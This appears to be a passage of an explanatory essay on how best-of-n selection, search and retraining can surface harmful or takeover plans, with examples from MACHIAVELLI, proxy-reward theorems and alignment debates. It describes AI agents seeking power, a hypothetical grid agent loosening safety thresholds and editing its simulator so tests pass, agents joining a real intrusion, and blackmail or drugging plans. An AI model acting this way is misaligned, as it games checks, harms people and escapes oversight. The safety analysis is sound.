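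The proof assumes that the parts are independent and that the score is their average, and the paper acknowledges that neither is true of real language models. Selecting at every part also means running the scoring model far more often, which can take a lot of compute. But the paper compares its setup to process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning and have improved results over scoring only the final answer.

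*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives figures for a method that picks among K continuations after every 16 tokens. The table lists upper bounds on the KL divergence for whole answers and the lowest of the rewards the method tries to balance. The last column gives the number of complete answers that best-of-n would need to match each bound.

| Continuations per block (K) | KL divergence, at most | Lowest reward | Equivalent best-of-n on complete answers |
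|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 nats | 0.68 | 47 |
| 4 | 9.4 nats | 0.95 | 34,000 |
| 8 | 18.1 nats | 1.13 | 200 million |
| 16 | 27.7 nats | 1.27 | 3 trillion |

Each bound is about 15 times the single-choice formula log K − (K − 1)/K, as expected for answers about 15 blocks long. The true divergences may be smaller. The rewards come from scoring models, so they don't measure whether people would have liked the answers better.

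Selection this strong also matters for forecast errors, because even one round can be too much. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on grade-school math problems rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. If it rises and then falls, more selection past the peak only lowers it. A group that found a safe n for one yearly choice could pass that peak by using the same n every week.

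### Revision, tree search and retraining

Instead of making weekly choices, the group could revise a single plan for ten rounds, each time scoring 16 variations of the best draft so far and keeping the winner. If a harmful plan needs ten particular clauses, and each variation has a 10% chance of adding the next one, the arithmetic is the same as for the ten weeks. The final plan contains all ten clauses up to 13% of the time, after the predictor has scored only 160 drafts.

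A clause is added only if the score favors it in its own round, so a clause that lowers the forecast until a later one makes it useful will lose. But unlike with the weekly choices, nothing has happened yet when the tenth round ends, so a manager can read the whole plan before anyone acts on it.

Tree search relaxes the condition on the score by keeping several unfinished plans at once, so a draft that looks mediocre after three rounds can survive until the clause that makes it valuable is added. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* describes a related method by Puri and colleagues, which keeps n partial answers and repeatedly draws n of them, favoring those with higher scores, before extending each one. Evolutionary search is similar but makes random changes instead of extensions. As the number of surviving drafts grows, all of these methods get closer to searching every combination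 of clauses. Turner and Tadepalli note that in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a tree search that explored all 1,000 steps exhaustively would find the final screen with the highest reward, although nobody plays the game that way in practice.

Selection can also accumulate inside the language model. Developers can train a model on the winners of best-of-n, so that a single draw from the new model resembles the best of n draws from the old one. Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN is a method of this kind. If the training worked perfectly with n = 16, the rounds would combine like this:

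1. After one round, a single draw is as good as the best of 16 from the original model.
2. The best of 16 draws from that model is the best of 16 groups of 16, which is the best of 256 from the original. The second round trains a model to produce this in one draw.
3. After five rounds, a single draw matches the best of 16^5, or 1,048,576.

No round drew more than 16 samples per question. Suppose a takeover plan comes up once in a million samples from the original model and always scores highest. One round of best-of-16 would return it 0.0016% of the time, and drawing all 80 samples at once and keeping the best would return it 0.008% of the time. The model produced by the fifth round would write it 65% of the time.

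Real training falls short of this, because a model can copy only what its samples contain. With one question and 16 samples, a one-in-a-million plan will almost never turn up. But developers train on many questions at once. With 100,000 questions, the first round draws 1.6 million samples, and a bad habit that occurs once in a million would appear once or twice and be selected. If the model generalized the habit as the ideal calculation assumes, it would appear about 26 times in the second round and about 400 times in the third. A measurement of the harmful share made before training would no longer apply, so developers would have to measure it again after every round.

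### Human-written choices in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark tests something close to the weekly choices, with options that people wrote. Pan and colleagues built it in 2023 from 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. The player reads a scene, picks from a short list of actions, and reads what happens next. According to *BELLS* (2024), a framework for testing AI safeguards, the benchmark has 572,322 labeled scenes. The labels record how each scene affects the player's power and other characters' well-being, and whether the player breaks rules against acts such as lying and stealing. They cover four kinds of power: physical energy, money, influence over other people's well-being, and social standing.

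*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) reproduces a game scene in which an enemy, Sir Percy Renfrew, has been aiming a rifle at the player and turns to face the player's friend. The player can draw a gun and shoot him, grab the rifle, or kick his legs from under him. The game rewards the player for eliminating Renfrew, so an agent that ranks the three options by expected reward will tend to shoot.

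Pan and colleagues found that agents trained only for reward reached the most goals and behaved unethically most often, according to a summary in the survey *AI Deception* (2023). *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on ten of the games, training a separate agent on each for 50,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Each agent learned to estimate the reward that would eventually follow each available action. Its scores therefore take later steps into account, like those of a predictor that anticipates the loop's own later choices.

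Each agent then played its game ten times. The table shows points as a percentage of those available, and scales the other totals so that an agent picking at random gets 100.

| Agent | Points | Power | Harm to others | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for reward | 29.7% | 164 | 177 | 162 |
| Trained for reward with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7% | 106 | 106 | 106 |
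| Llama 2 7B, choosing from the list | 12.8% | 101 | 98 | 104 |
| Trained for reward, then steered | 15.6% | 96 | 102 | 100 |

The reward-trained agents gained 64% more power than random ones while choosing from the same lists. The random agent scores 100 rather than 0 because the game writers filled the lists with chances to gain power and hurt people, which make for a better story. A hospital's weekly agenda would probably contain fewer of them. Mujtaba and colleagues also chose the ten games that covered the most kinds of violation.

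Some of the increase may come from agents lasting longer. The scores are totals over a whole game, and some choices end a game early, so an agent that avoids bad endings has more scenes in which to collect power and break rules. Some of the increase comes from the games' writers attaching rewards to violent acts, as in the Renfrew scene. The benchmark supports the claim that training for reward makes AI agents gain more power when they choose from options that people wrote. But it doesn't compare an agent that looks ahead with one that looks only at the next scene, so it can't show how much of the gain came from combining steps.

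The "artificial conscience" is a language model that scores each action for immorality, harm and power, and lowers the action's estimated reward during training if the score passes a threshold. It removed about 90% of the extra power, with a loss of only 2 of the 29.7 points. Most of the extra power evidently wasn't needed to earn the points in these games.

The last row of the table shows a newer method that needs no retraining. Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize particular kinds of bad action. During play, the method averages the agent's probabilities with ones that favor actions the classifiers label as clean. This brought power down to about the random level but lost most of the extra points. By reversing the method, they also steered agents trained with a conscience back toward killing and deception.

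The classifiers found about 90% of the actions they were looking for, on average. A check like this works better against a long chain, because blocking one step is enough to break it. If a check stopped each of ten required steps 90% of the time, and its misses were independent, all ten would get through once in ten billion tries. Even a check that stopped each step only 20% of the time would let the full chain through about 11% of the time. But a classifier for stealing or deception looks at one action at a time, and it would probably not flag quarterly board meetings, which involve neither. A check would have to look at the sequence to catch the hospital's four steps. *BELLS* used 200 recorded MACHIAVELLI games for a test of that kind, with half the players prompted to behave ethically and half to do as much harm as they could.

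### Agents with open-ended tools

In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli wrote that trained agents weren't dangerous because they couldn't learn sequences of actions complicated enough to resist their designers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of the agents had joined the attack.

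That is evidence about agents that developers have trained on long tasks and given open-ended tools. At each step, such an agent can write any action its tools accept, and its training has rewarded it for finishing the job. The hospital group's loop can take only actions from its candidate set, so the incident is only weak evidence about a group choosing among three plans once a year. The comparison is closer if the group has a language model propose new actions every hour, lets the computer carry out the winning actions, and trains both the model and the predictor on the results.

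## What a short list costs in usefulness

A hospital group that chooses among three plans a year can't choose a plan its managers didn't think of. If the best of the three would bring the average wait down to 47 minutes, even a perfect predictor can't bring it down to 46. Sampling more plans from a language model might, but each extra sample can also raise the chance that the group adopts a harmful one.

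### What each extra sample buys

Suppose the quality of sampled plans follows a bell curve and the predictor makes no errors. The best of n samples then beats an average one by at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations, for this reason:

1. Let M be the quality of the best plan, in standard deviations above average, and pick any positive number t. The best plan is one of the n, so e^(tM) is at most the sum of e^(t × quality) over all n plans.
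2. For a bell curve, e^(t × quality) averages e^(t²/2). The average of e^(tM) is therefore at most n·e^(t²/2).
3. Because the exponential curves upward, e raised to t times the average of M is no larger than the average of e^(tM).
4. Taking logarithms, the average of M is at most (ln n)/t + t/2. Setting t to √(2 ln n) makes this as small as possible, and it comes to √(2 ln n).

To double this ceiling, the group has to quadruple ln n, which means raising n to the fourth power. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 4 minutes of waiting and an assumed rate of one harmful plan per million sampled. Its last column is the np bound, which holds even if harmful plans always rank first.

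| Samples (n) | KL divergence, in nats | Ceiling on the gain | Average gain with perfect forecasts | Minutes saved | Chance of a harmful plan, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.67 | 1.03 | 4.1 | 0.0004% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.35 | 1.77 | 7.1 | 0.0016% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 3.33 | 2.83 | 11.3 | 0.026% |
| 65,536 | 10.09 | 4.71 | 4.29 | 17.2 | 6.6% |

Going from 16 samples to 65,536 exactly doubles the ceiling on the gain and makes the limit on harm 4,096 times higher. The average gain grows by a factor of 2.4, more than the ceiling does, because small samples fall further short of their ceiling. About 2,900 samples would double the average gain of best-of-16.

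The group can use these figures to decide when to stop sampling. To take invented values, suppose it values each minute off the average wait at £1 million and counts a harmful plan as a £10 billion loss. Each extra sample then adds at most £10,000 of expected harm. The second sample shortens the average wait by 2.3 minutes, which is worth £2.3 million, but by about the 140th, the benefit of another sample has fallen to £10,000, the same as the most harm it could add. If the loss were £1 trillion, the group should stop at three samples. With 65,536 samples and the smaller loss, it could accept over £600 million of expected harm to save £17 million of waiting time.

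Forecast errors lower these gains, and past some number of samples a flawed score can make the winners worse.

A better source of plans can replace many samples. If the managers' plans are on average one standard deviation better than the model's and vary just as much, the best of their three plans matches the best of about 19 samples from the model. If they are two standard deviations better, it takes about 270 samples. A short list therefore loses little usefulness where people already have good ideas, but a lot where nobody does.

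### What sampling and search have achieved

Many tasks have right answers that a program can recognize, and on these, extra samples improve results faster than the bell curve suggests. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and the checker is always right, 16 tries solve it 56% of the time. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school math problems, using a trained model as the checker. A model with 6 billion parameters that picked from 100 of its own answers did slightly better than a model with 175 billion that answered once. Results got worse past about 400 answers, probably because the larger samples contained wrong answers that the checker rated highly.

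AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, depends on candidates that no person proposed. Language models rewrite a program, a computer runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes. Google DeepMind says a rule AlphaEvolve wrote for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers.

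No list written by three engineers would have contained these programs. AlphaEvolve scores a great many candidates, but they can do very few kinds of thing. A matrix multiplication program either gives the right product or doesn't, and a job-assignment rule decides only which machine gets which job. The hospital group can't use this approach for a yearly plan, because a plan can affect anything the group touches and can be tested quickly only by forecast. It could use the approach for smaller questions, such as the order in which patients are scanned.

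The board game Diplomacy gives evidence about the opposite restriction, in which the moves can have large effects but the system considers only those that people would make. Seven players write orders for their armies in secret, then reveal them together. In 2020, Facebook researchers published SearchBot, which played the version without negotiation and searched only the orders that its model of human play rated most likely. It reached the top 2% of players on a popular website. A year later, the same laboratory trained an agent without any human games. It did very well in a two-player version, but in the full game its style didn't fit with that of opponents who played like people.

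Diplodocus, a 2022 agent that plays Diplomacy, learned by playing itself, with a penalty for departing from human-like play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, both versions of the agent averaged higher scores than everyone who had played more than two games. Staying close to human moves evidently did little harm to its scores and may even have helped, because a player succeeds in Diplomacy partly by doing what others expect of an ally. Familiar actions have no such advantage in the search for a cure for a disease.

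AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, rarely makes moves that experts find incomprehensible, according to the forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* Many of those moves make sense once an expert plays out a few variations. The post counts a move as comprehensible if an expert can explain why it is a top candidate, even if the expert can't explain why it is best. A system limited to moves that experts would list might therefore keep much of AlphaZero's strength, since most of the skill lies in choosing among them. It might not keep all of it, because one unexpected move can decide a game.

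### What counts as a catastrophe

In the table above, the score is assumed to be correct except for rare harmful plans. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens when a designer unknowingly leaves something out of the score, and how much the designer would have to specify to make an unlimited search safe.

The same three researchers proposed a definition of catastrophe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). They rejected the best possible outcome as the standard, since an imperfect outcome can still leave people better off. They also rejected the worst possible outcome, since only a malicious system would aim for it. For example, people who clear a rainforest harm its animals without trying to, and the animals would fare even worse if people set out to torture them.

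Instead they use two reference values:

- The *baseline value* is what people can expect if nobody deploys the system.
- The *orthogonal value* is what they can expect from a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. To make this precise, Marklund and colleagues take the simplest probability distribution over courses of events that is independent of those preferences, where "simplest" means that the shortest computer program describes it.

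For any number η between 0 and 1, performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than the baseline by only a tiny η. At η = 1, the system has undone everything that made the starting point better than an arbitrary arrangement of the world. In the building game Minecraft, for example, a world with every block chosen at random contains no buildings or parks, so a player who had spent years on a city would lose all of it.

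In the hospital example, we could score the baseline 100 and a world arranged without regard for patients 0. The evening-nurse contract with its penalty clause might lower the group's score to 98, which is 0.02-catastrophic. A plan that lowered it to 40 would be 0.6-catastrophic. A takeover that leaves waiting times unchanged might also score close to 100 at first, but its true score would depend on what the people in charge did afterwards.

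### How much information a safe objective needs

The theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how they came about. The hospital group's forecast waiting time is one. The model has four parts:

- The environment gives the probability of each outcome under each policy.
- A *true reward* between −1 and 1 says how much the designer values each outcome.
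- The designer writes a *proxy reward* without knowing the environment.
- The agent learns the environment perfectly, then follows the policy with the highest average proxy reward.

This is the argmax over everything the system could do, with an accurate predictor. Marklund and colleagues measure the *mutual information* between the true and proxy rewards, meaning the number of bits that the proxy carries about what the designer wants. A designer who conveys those wishes in a fixed-length message needs at least that many bits. They prove that if the agent's average true reward reaches a safety threshold V†, then

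information ≥ (1/α) × D(V†, V₀ + σ₀/2).

Here α is the *attainability*, the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over environments. V₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the best objective someone could write with no information about the designer's wishes. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins with the given probabilities of heads.

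They explain the result with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe:

1. Sort all the outcomes at random into L piles. The environment makes one pile attainable, and the designer doesn't know which.
2. The agent takes whichever outcome in that pile has the highest proxy reward.
3. The agent is usually safe only if the proxy ranks a safe outcome highest in most of the piles.
4. The rewards are independent, so getting one pile right doesn't help with any other. The designer needs L times the information for one pile.

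Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, there are a million piles, and the designer wants a safe result 99% of the time. The designer must then supply about 9.8 bits of information per pile, or about 1.2 megabytes in total, which is easy to do. The requirement becomes hopeless only if safe outcomes are far rarer than one in 1,000.

Marklund and colleagues think safe outcomes are very rare. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, where an outcome is the whole stream of data the agent will ever see. Specifying one stream might take terabytes, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them, because any particular stream is very unlikely to be attainable. If each safe outcome takes a terabyte to specify, the safe share is one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. Most possible data streams are noise, as are most strings of 1,000 words, so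 a share that small may be right if every stream counts as a separate outcome.

The same example shows how the failure could look in practice. Suppose the agent's proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which start when a sensor crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would probably never get a change accepted, so the danger comes from competence. The utility could forbid this particular trick once it knew about it, but it couldn't list every trick in advance. (This is a thought experiment. Nobody ran such an agent.)

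The bound relies heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent, which means that learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. Under this assumption, knowing that a designer dislikes a blackout on Monday would be no evidence that they would dislike one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by dividing the outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and different cells have independent rewards. The same bound then holds, with α now the attainability of a whole cell.

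This would help the designer a great deal if cells were easy to attain, but Marklund and colleagues argue that they aren't. They consider environments without chance events and assume that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, which leaves α as small as before.

That assumption is doubtful for the distinctions that matter most to the hospital group. "The board keeps its veto" covers a huge number of outcomes, and the group can bring about at least one of them in nearly every environment. The attainability of that cell is therefore close to 1, and the factor of 1/α has almost no effect. The theorem seems to be a stronger warning about values with thousands of unrelated details than about a few broad prohibitions that people know how to state.

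A written list can be safe with a crude score because it breaks another of the theorem's assumptions, that what the agent can achieve is independent of what the designer wants. The managers wrote down only plans they considered acceptable, so their three plans carry information about their wishes that the waiting-time score lacks. A language model trained on human writing supplies some of this information too, through the plans it rarely proposes. An argmax over every 1,000-word plan gets none of it from its candidates, so the score would have to contain all of it.

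### Limited optimization can beat doing nothing

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Let P₀ be a uniform choice among the best policies that someone could pick without any information. The agent now chooses its distribution P over policies to maximize

λ × (average proxy reward) − (KL divergence of P from P₀).

The number λ sets the optimization pressure. By the theorem, some proxy and some positive λ give a better average result than P₀, however few bits the designer can supply. The only condition is that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value.

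The reason is that raising λ slightly from zero changes the average true reward by λ times the covariance between the proxy and the true reward under P₀. A proxy that agrees with the designer slightly more often than chance therefore helps at first. The theorem guarantees only that a good λ exists. It doesn't specify how large λ may be or how much the agent will gain, or give the designer a way to find the right value.

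The hospital group's good range of optimization pressure might be narrow. A smaller penalty per nat of KL divergence means more pressure. Suppose waits under ordinary sampled plans average 55 minutes, with a standard deviation of 4, and are forecast perfectly. Suppose also that one sample in a million is a takeover that is forecast to cut waits to 6 minutes but actually leaves them at 55.

| Penalty per nat, in minutes | Chance of the takeover | Average real minutes saved |
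|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.002% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.04% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 11% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 99.98% | 0.001 |

A group that saw waits get shorter as it lowered the penalty from 16 to 8 to 4 would have good reason to try 3, and would then adopt the takeover five times out of six. Best-of-16 does much better, saving 7.1 minutes with a 0.0016% chance of the takeover, because it is unaffected by the size of the takeover's lead.

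Marklund and colleagues point out that limiting an AI system's capability also limits its usefulness. They suggest that a system could instead keep learning what its designer wants by asking about outcomes it is unsure of and taking feedback as it acts. For the hospital group, that could mean bringing the top-scoring plan to the board each time and changing how plans are scored after every rejection. Marklund and colleagues also note that their model doesn't directly describe a trained system with fixed parameters, which may not be maximizing anything when people use it. The hospital's loop fits the model better because it explicitly maximizes a score every time it runs.

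### Are most plans for hard goals dangerous?

Some researchers think no list of safe plans would contain anything useful for the hardest goals. Rob Bensinger argues for a version of this in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), which builds on work by his colleagues Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He imagines a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write, weighted by length. We know only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing software that runs a fast emulation of a human brain. Bensinger expects that carrying out the plan would kill everyone. A plan that succeeds at something so hard usually involves acquiring abilities that could do many other dangerous things. Because of instrumental convergence, such plans also tend to gather resources and remove threats. People can be threats, and their bodies, food and air are usable resources.

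He argues that the danger comes from the task itself, since even an AI that only prints such a plan would be dangerous as soon as someone followed it.

The next table shows what share of the plans that meet a target are takeovers, using the bell curve and the one-in-a-million takeover from above.

| Target for the forecast wait | Ordinary plans that meet it | Share of successful plans that are takeovers |
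|---|---|---|
| 47 minutes | 1 in 44 | 0.004% |
| 43 minutes | 1 in 740 | 0.07% |
| 39 minutes | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 35 minutes | 1 in 3.5 million | 78% |
| 31 minutes | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Takeovers are equally rare at every target. They dominate at the hardest targets because ordinary plans that meet the target become rarer than takeovers. The target at which this happens depends on where the plans come from. If the managers had supplied them, takeovers might have been a thousand times rarer and ordinary successes more common, so takeovers would start to dominate only at a harder target.

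Bensinger's conclusion also depends on drawing from every plan that could be written down. He concedes in a footnote that neither random sampling nor human thinking approximates machine learning well. But he says people are optimistic about real plans because those plans are weak or because human brains produced them, and he expects neither to hold for future AI. A commenter on the forum copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objects that training a neural network favors simple solutions, so it doesn't sample evenly from everything that works, though the commenter wasn't sure how much this mattered. The preference for simplicity may not help much, since "take control, then do the task" is a fairly simple plan.

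In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum writer paraphrases a real conversation in which John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, explains why reading the plans might not solve the problem. He thinks people imagine asking a question-answering AI for 100 ways to cure cancer and finding half of them reasonable. In his view, most plans don't work, and most that do involve gaining power in ways that conflict with human values, because specifying those values takes many more bits than pursuing a goal. If one successful plan in 10,000 were acceptable and a reviewer needed an hour for each, finding one would take about five years of full-time work, even if the reviewer never made a mistake.

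The researcher Richard Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with a series of tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster, through proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) and founding a billion-dollar company, to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it is plainly false for chess. Ngo granted that it might hold for the galaxy, and asked what would make curing cancer one of the dangerous tasks. People find chess hard because evolution didn't prepare them for it, and a program that poses no threat can beat them. Curing cancer might be hard for people in the same way.

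Several commenters answered that chess is safe because programmers can completely describe the moves that the program searches. One commenter imagined asking a system that can offer any advice for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. It recommends asking him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that his opponent knows about his affair, and he loses on purpose. Another commenter expected a sufficiently powerful optimizer to gather computing power, protect its servers and drug the grandmaster.

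Chess is a good example of a narrow candidate set, but it is poor evidence about wide ones. It shows that difficulty alone doesn't make a search dangerous. One commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is very hard, but the task is isolated because a proof is a string of symbols that a computer can check. Planning for a company is less isolated because the plan is partly about outwitting competitors, who are people.

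Ngo agreed that a very powerful, goal-directed system would do harm when given almost any task. He wanted to know how goal-directed the *first* system able to do a given task would have to be. He hoped that early systems would be much better at science than at taking over the world, though he expected this reasoning to fail once systems became general enough. Nobody in the discussion gave a way to measure that threshold.

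The post *Chess bots do not have goals* extends the argument that search can be harmless. After training, a chess program gets no reward for winning. It doesn't know that the positions it sees belong to one game, and it doesn't seek out more games to win. This is convincing about chess programs, but nobody gave the predictor in the hospital example a goal either, and the takeover still ranked first.

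Resources may also matter more than great skill. The post on forecasting superintelligence estimates AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and a grandmaster's at about 2,500, with a pawn worth around 200 points. On this basis, it predicts that the grandmaster should reliably win if AlphaZero starts without its queen. If the same holds outside chess, a planner with brilliant ideas but few resources would often fail. That would be reassuring about poorly resourced systems, but it would also strengthen Bensinger's point that successful plans for hard goals tend to gather resources first.

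How much danger people will accept depends on how badly they want the result. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AI that could carry out some pivotal feat of engineering if its chance of killing more than a billion people were below 50%. If one sampled plan in a million were that deadly, he could draw about 500,000 samples under the np bound. The best of them would be about 4.7 standard deviations better than an average plan. If the feat needed a better plan than that, drawing more samples from the same source would exceed his limit before it was likely to produce one.
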